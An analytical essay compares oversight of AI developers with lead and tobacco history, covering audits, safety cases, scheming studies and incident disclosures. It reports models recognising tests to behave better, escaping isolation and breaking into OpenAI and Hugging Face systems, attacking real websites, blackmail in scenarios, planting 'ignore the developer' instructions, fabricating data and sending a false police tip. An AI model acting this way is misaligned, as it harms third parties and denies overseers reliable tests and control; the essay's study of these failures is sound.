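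The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The British government already employs evaluators at the UK AI Security Institute, which it founded in 2023.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | Yes, the accord is voluntary |
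| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | No |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The US government | Presumably the US government | No, if it becomes law |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | British taxpayers | Yes, it tests models by agreement |

A developer that chooses its own auditor can benefit even if every auditor is honest. Suppose there are ten competent firms, and each has a one-in-ten chance of approving a developer whose controls are inadequate. If somebody else picks the firm at random, such a developer has a 10 per cent chance of passing. If the firms' judgments are independent and the developer can tell in advance which would approve it, its chance of finding at least one is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). An auditor's published work may reveal its leanings, just as the drug companies could see from Morganroth's papers which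 measure he preferred.

In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random selection of factories, the economists had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked with repeat measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show whether choosing the auditor matters more than paying, although the opioid studies that the FDA ordered and the manufacturers paid for suggest that it does.

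Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working, not whether its models are aligned. An auditor at the Kettering Laboratory in 1950 could have accurately reported that Kehoe's staff measured blood lead carefully and compared it with the threshold of 80 micrograms, even though that threshold was wrong.

The UK institute can devise its own tests, and no developer can fire its staff. However, Geoffrey Irving, whom it hired to lead its research, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such ties to the industry are hard to avoid while developers train so many of the specialists, and they probably make the institute better at its job. Its greater weakness is that it was set up without legal power to demand access to a model, so a developer that disliked its reports could stop cooperating.

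The SAFE AI Act would avoid this problem because developers could neither choose their evaluators nor keep them out. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, the draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it.

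## What alignment tests can detect and what developers have disclosed

Unless Congress passes such a law, each developer decides for itself when a model is too dangerous to train or release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with written policies on this. METR found that nine of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. An example is being able to help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

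OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

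Such thresholds are stricter than the Kehoe paradigm because a developer that respects them will hold back a model before it has hurt anyone. OpenAI did so in August 2026 with Astra, an unreleased model. The company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It kept much of its work with Astra on hold until it could move that work to more secure systems.

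But the company also chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides when the safeguards are good enough, much as Kehoe both set the danger level for lead and measured how far below it the public was. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example of a developer assessing its own work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. In October it announced that it had met this goal ahead of schedule, based on its own comparison. It may well be right, and it keeps its old goals online so readers can see whether it has lowered them, but they cannot repeat the comparison.

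These thresholds also mostly concern what a model can do, and a model below all of them could still deceive its users. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. In July 2026, an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release caused the company's most serious incident so far. During a cybersecurity test, the model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It then broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

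### Safety cases and the burden of proof

After that incident OpenAI began to adopt *safety cases*, which aviation and nuclear power already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to stand up to criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

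OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

This reverses part of the Kehoe paradigm. In 1925, Joseph Aub wanted proof that leaded gasoline was not poisonous before sales resumed, and OpenAI now accepts that it owes a similar kind of argument. Even S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to think that waiting for scientific proof of harm was "a formula for inaction and delay" (quoted in Hiscott, *Smokescreen*, 2025).

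OpenAI still oversees its own safety reviews, through its advisory group and a board committee, whereas a regulator can reject a nuclear operator's safety case. No law requires OpenAI to keep its promise, just as none required Ethyl to keep Kehoe's. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

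Kehoe could have written a respectable safety case, because his four claims about lead formed a structured argument with measurements behind each step. A reviewer inside the Kettering Laboratory would probably have approved it. Writing the argument down helps mainly if a critic can read it, find the weak step and get the evidence to test that step.

OpenAI's November document acknowledges that developers cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so during research the company mainly relies on isolating and monitoring its models. Once staff begin to use a model in their work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment. A model must pass further tests before staff can use it this way, so much depends on what those tests can detect.

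### Tests that a model can recognise

Kehoe's measure was coarse because he looked only for visible poisoning. Alignment tests have an additional problem because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models both test material and records of real use. Given one example of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

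In their 2025 study of scheming, Apollo and OpenAI trained models not to break rules covertly. OpenAI's o3 covertly broke rules in 13 per cent of test cases before the training and 0.4 per cent afterwards. But the trained models' written reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to remove these mentions, covert rule-breaking became more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models learning to recognise tests.

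A clean test result is weaker evidence of alignment if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a misaligned model would misbehave in 5 per cent of the scenarios it takes to be real, and a developer runs 100 scenarios. If the model recognises none of them as tests, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of passing them all (0.95^100). If it recognises nine in ten and behaves well in those, its chance of misbehaving in any one scenario falls to 0.5 per cent, and its chance of passing all 100 rises to about 61 per cent (0.995^100). Assuming that an aligned model always passes, a clean result multiplies the odds of alignment by about 170 in the first case and by 1.65 in the second. Running 1,000 scenarios would restore most of the lost evidence, but no number of scenarios would help if the model recognised every one.

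Developers have to judge how serious this problem is for their own models. In an April 2026 update on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence. That may have been correct, but the whole assessment depended on it, and outsiders could do little to check it.

A model can also behave worse when it believes its surroundings are simulated. In several of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Open Magazine's *Claude Found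 the Internet* reports that one model stopped after noticing that it had broken into an unrelated party's system, another went on believing it was in a simulation, and an older model continued even after recognising that its target might be real.

The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test* reports that Anthropic at first classed these incidents as operational errors, not alignment failures, because the models had reasonably assumed they were in a simulation. The older model's conduct is hard to explain this way. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributed the incidents to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had seen both in earlier tests, but those tests had not shown that these problems would lead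 to attacks on real companies.

Fixing the failures that one test reveals does not necessarily fix others. Anthropic found that models would use blackmail in invented scenarios, and later reported substantial progress on those scenarios. Its later case studies describe AI agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was standing in for someone else. The model a company submits for testing can also differ from the one it sells. Hiscott cites reports that Meta may have entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public comparison.

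### Looking inside the model

Researchers can try to avoid these problems through *interpretability* research, which attempts to work out what a model's internal activity means instead of relying on its answers. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), this research is becoming more urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

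Anthropic already uses some interpretability tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has also moved away from its original aim of fully explaining how a neural network works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had made a year earlier. These decisions are sensible if partial tools can prevent harm soon. They also mean that neither team expects to be able to determine soon, by examining a model's internal workings, whether it is aligned.

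Alignment may be harder to check than lead, partly because AI models keep changing. Patterson's instruments improved while lead stayed the same, so each decade's measurements could correct the previous decade's. Interpretability tools are improving too, but the models are changing just as quickly, and the older method of reading what a model writes may catch less over time.

### What happens to critics

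Companies have taken action against some of their critics. Google fired Timnit Gebru, and OpenAI's former exit agreements put departing employees' shares at risk. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages, including those to California legislators. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding the group, which had sided with Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company.

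Bak-Coleman and colleagues add the case of Frances Haugen, who leaked Meta's internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers' mental health. They conclude that technology companies routinely detect harms without disclosing them, and punish employees who object. Their examples show that this happens, but "routinely" is a strong word for a handful of cases, none of which concerned alignment.

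Researchers may also hold back without being threatened. In *What just happened?*, a former OpenAI employee accuses alignment researchers of an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people". The writer admits voting down another person's criticism of their field on a discussion site for fear it would alienate OpenAI. Someone who hopes to influence a company from within has a respectable reason to stay on good terms with it, and may keep quiet without being ordered to.

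Critics of AI developers are still in a better position than Patterson was in 1965 because they have other employers and funders, and a large audience. For example, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), who doesn't need Anthropic's permission to publish, calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but "still inadequate" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### Developers' findings against themselves

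AI developers volunteer bad news about their own products fairly often, which lead and tobacco companies seldom did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

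OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents in September 2026. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that an unreleased model wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another model searched public code for leaked access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, then fabricated earnings data when it could not find the real figures.

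These six disclosures are better evidence of openness than the reports about Hugging Face or government websites, because nobody outside OpenAI would otherwise have known about the instructions in those summaries. When a model breaks into someone else's system, the owner may notice and tell the press.

After the July incident, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it monitored. After a model in training got around its isolation on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

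A pause is more convincing than a statement of concern because it costs the company money, but its value depends on what evidence the company must produce before ending it. Ethyl stopped selling leaded gasoline for 13 months in 1925 and 1926, then resumed after a short study that could not have detected harm that develops slowly. OpenAI itself decided what evidence it would need to end its pause.

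Outsiders can confirm a developer's warning that a model is dangerous more easily than a claim that it is aligned. If a model breaks into a network, that proves it can, but a model that behaves well in a test could be either aligned or deceptive.

### Warnings about the technology, reassurance about the model

Many people at AI companies say openly that alignment is unsolved. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "responsibly scale at maximum speed". OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. Kehoe would not have made such admissions about lead, and there is no reassuring consensus about alignment today.

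Hiscott mentions the cynical explanation that industry leaders stress the danger to present themselves as the only people who can deal with it, and so gain influence over their own regulation. Asking for regulation does not prove good faith. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes, while some of its rivals opposed it. But the cynical explanation accounts less well for employees who say their own company should slow down.

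A developer can also give general warnings while offering reassurance about a particular product. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published its reasoning with an independent review by METR, which is much more than Ethyl did. Mowshowitz reports that METR has since questioned the methods of a risk report, which it could do because the argument was available to read. Still, if false reassurance about alignment ever took hold, it might begin with a series of reports like this one, each finding a low risk from the latest model, rather than with a claim that alignment had been solved.

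### What came out late

Some incidents were not disclosed for months. The earliest of OpenAI's six dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the company disclosed it. Anthropic's models had been reaching real systems since April 2026. The company reported the first three incidents a week after it began its review on July 23, so most of the delay came from not having looked sooner.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders while generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police had treated the tip as spam but called the delay "unacceptable".

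A delay of months is far better than the two decades for which DuPont and 3M withheld unfavourable studies of PFAS. But we can calculate delays only for incidents that have come to light, not for any that a company is still withholding. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for its September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents. Nobody outside the company could have done that search, or could now say what a different search would have found. The company's October report also withholds the names of the affected organisations and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both are good reasons, but without this information outsiders cannot check the word "minimal".

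OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for disclosure. Any employee can propose an incident, and the company promises to publish within six business days if the case is ready, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, will take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to the company's senior leaders, who may have the most to lose from publication.

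OpenAI has also disclosed that it missed one of its own targets. In August it expected staff to pause suspicious activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. On September 20 the monitoring system detected the model's contact with the chatbot within 15 minutes, and a person began to check three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. The company says it can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

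### Philosophers on each other's incentives

In 2026 more than 150 philosophers signed an open letter asking journals to make authors disclose ties to the AI industry. The signatories cite past industries that "problematically shaped research agendas", and tobacco and Purdue are common examples. They want authors to disclose close personal relationships with companies' employees as well as financial ties, and to do so for papers they have already published.

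One philosopher replied in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, supporting disclosure of funding but opposing these two extensions. The essay accepts that philosophers with industry money have a conflict of interest, but denies that it matters much, because most academic writing on the ethics of AI is hostile to the technology. The essay attributes this hostility to critical papers being easier to publish, grants going to people who can describe an ethical problem, and AI making academics' own work harder by flooding them with machine-written essays. The philosopher is enthusiastic about AI but takes no money from the industry, and thinks a few funded enthusiasts make the literature more balanced.

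The reply is right that universities have incentives too. If philosophers would criticise AI whether or not it was harmful, we learn little from their criticism but would learn a good deal from their approval, since it would go against their interests. Funding ties are also a poor guide to what a philosopher will conclude. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 97 per cent of the academics working on ethics had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. If the field is as critical as the reply claims, most of that money did not win the companies agreement.

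But opposite biases cancel out only if both sides study the same question. Philosophers mostly write about topics such as surveillance, unemployment and unfair algorithms, and readers can check much of their reasoning from the text alone. An article on surveillance can't correct a mistaken measurement of how often an unreleased model deceives its developer. Academic critics of AI would help offset a developer's bias about alignment only if they could examine the evidence for its claims.

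### Alignment research that made better products

*What just happened?* makes the more damaging charge that alignment research helped the leading companies build more capable systems "under the banner of safety". Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Several researchers who worried about alignment developed this method at OpenAI. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. OpenAI then used the method in ChatGPT, which brought billions of dollars into the industry.

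Some of the same people argued that alignment research needed stronger models to work on. Geoffrey Irving, who later joined the UK AI Security Institute, recalled that when OpenAI's models did not follow instructions, the team decided to "just make the language models stronger".

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers involved, has replied that human feedback was not very important to ChatGPT, and that training it on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect. The comparison with GPT-3 is evidence against his claim, though it measured people's preferences and not how the public would have received a different ChatGPT. The charge also relies on the writer's recollections and on guesses about other people's motives. The writer thinks alignment researchers take their effect on the world more seriously than any other group of similar size, and does not claim with confidence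 that speeding up AI has been bad.

A model that follows instructions is closer to what alignment researchers want and is also easier to sell. This overlap matters even if nobody acted in bad faith. Kehoe's research never made gasoline burn better, and the Council for Tobacco Research did not improve cigarettes. AI developers therefore have a stronger commercial reason than either industry had to pay for real progress, at least on failures that customers notice. They have much less reason to check whether a model misleads users while pleasing them, and the method that made ChatGPT popular rewards a model for pleasing the people who judge it.
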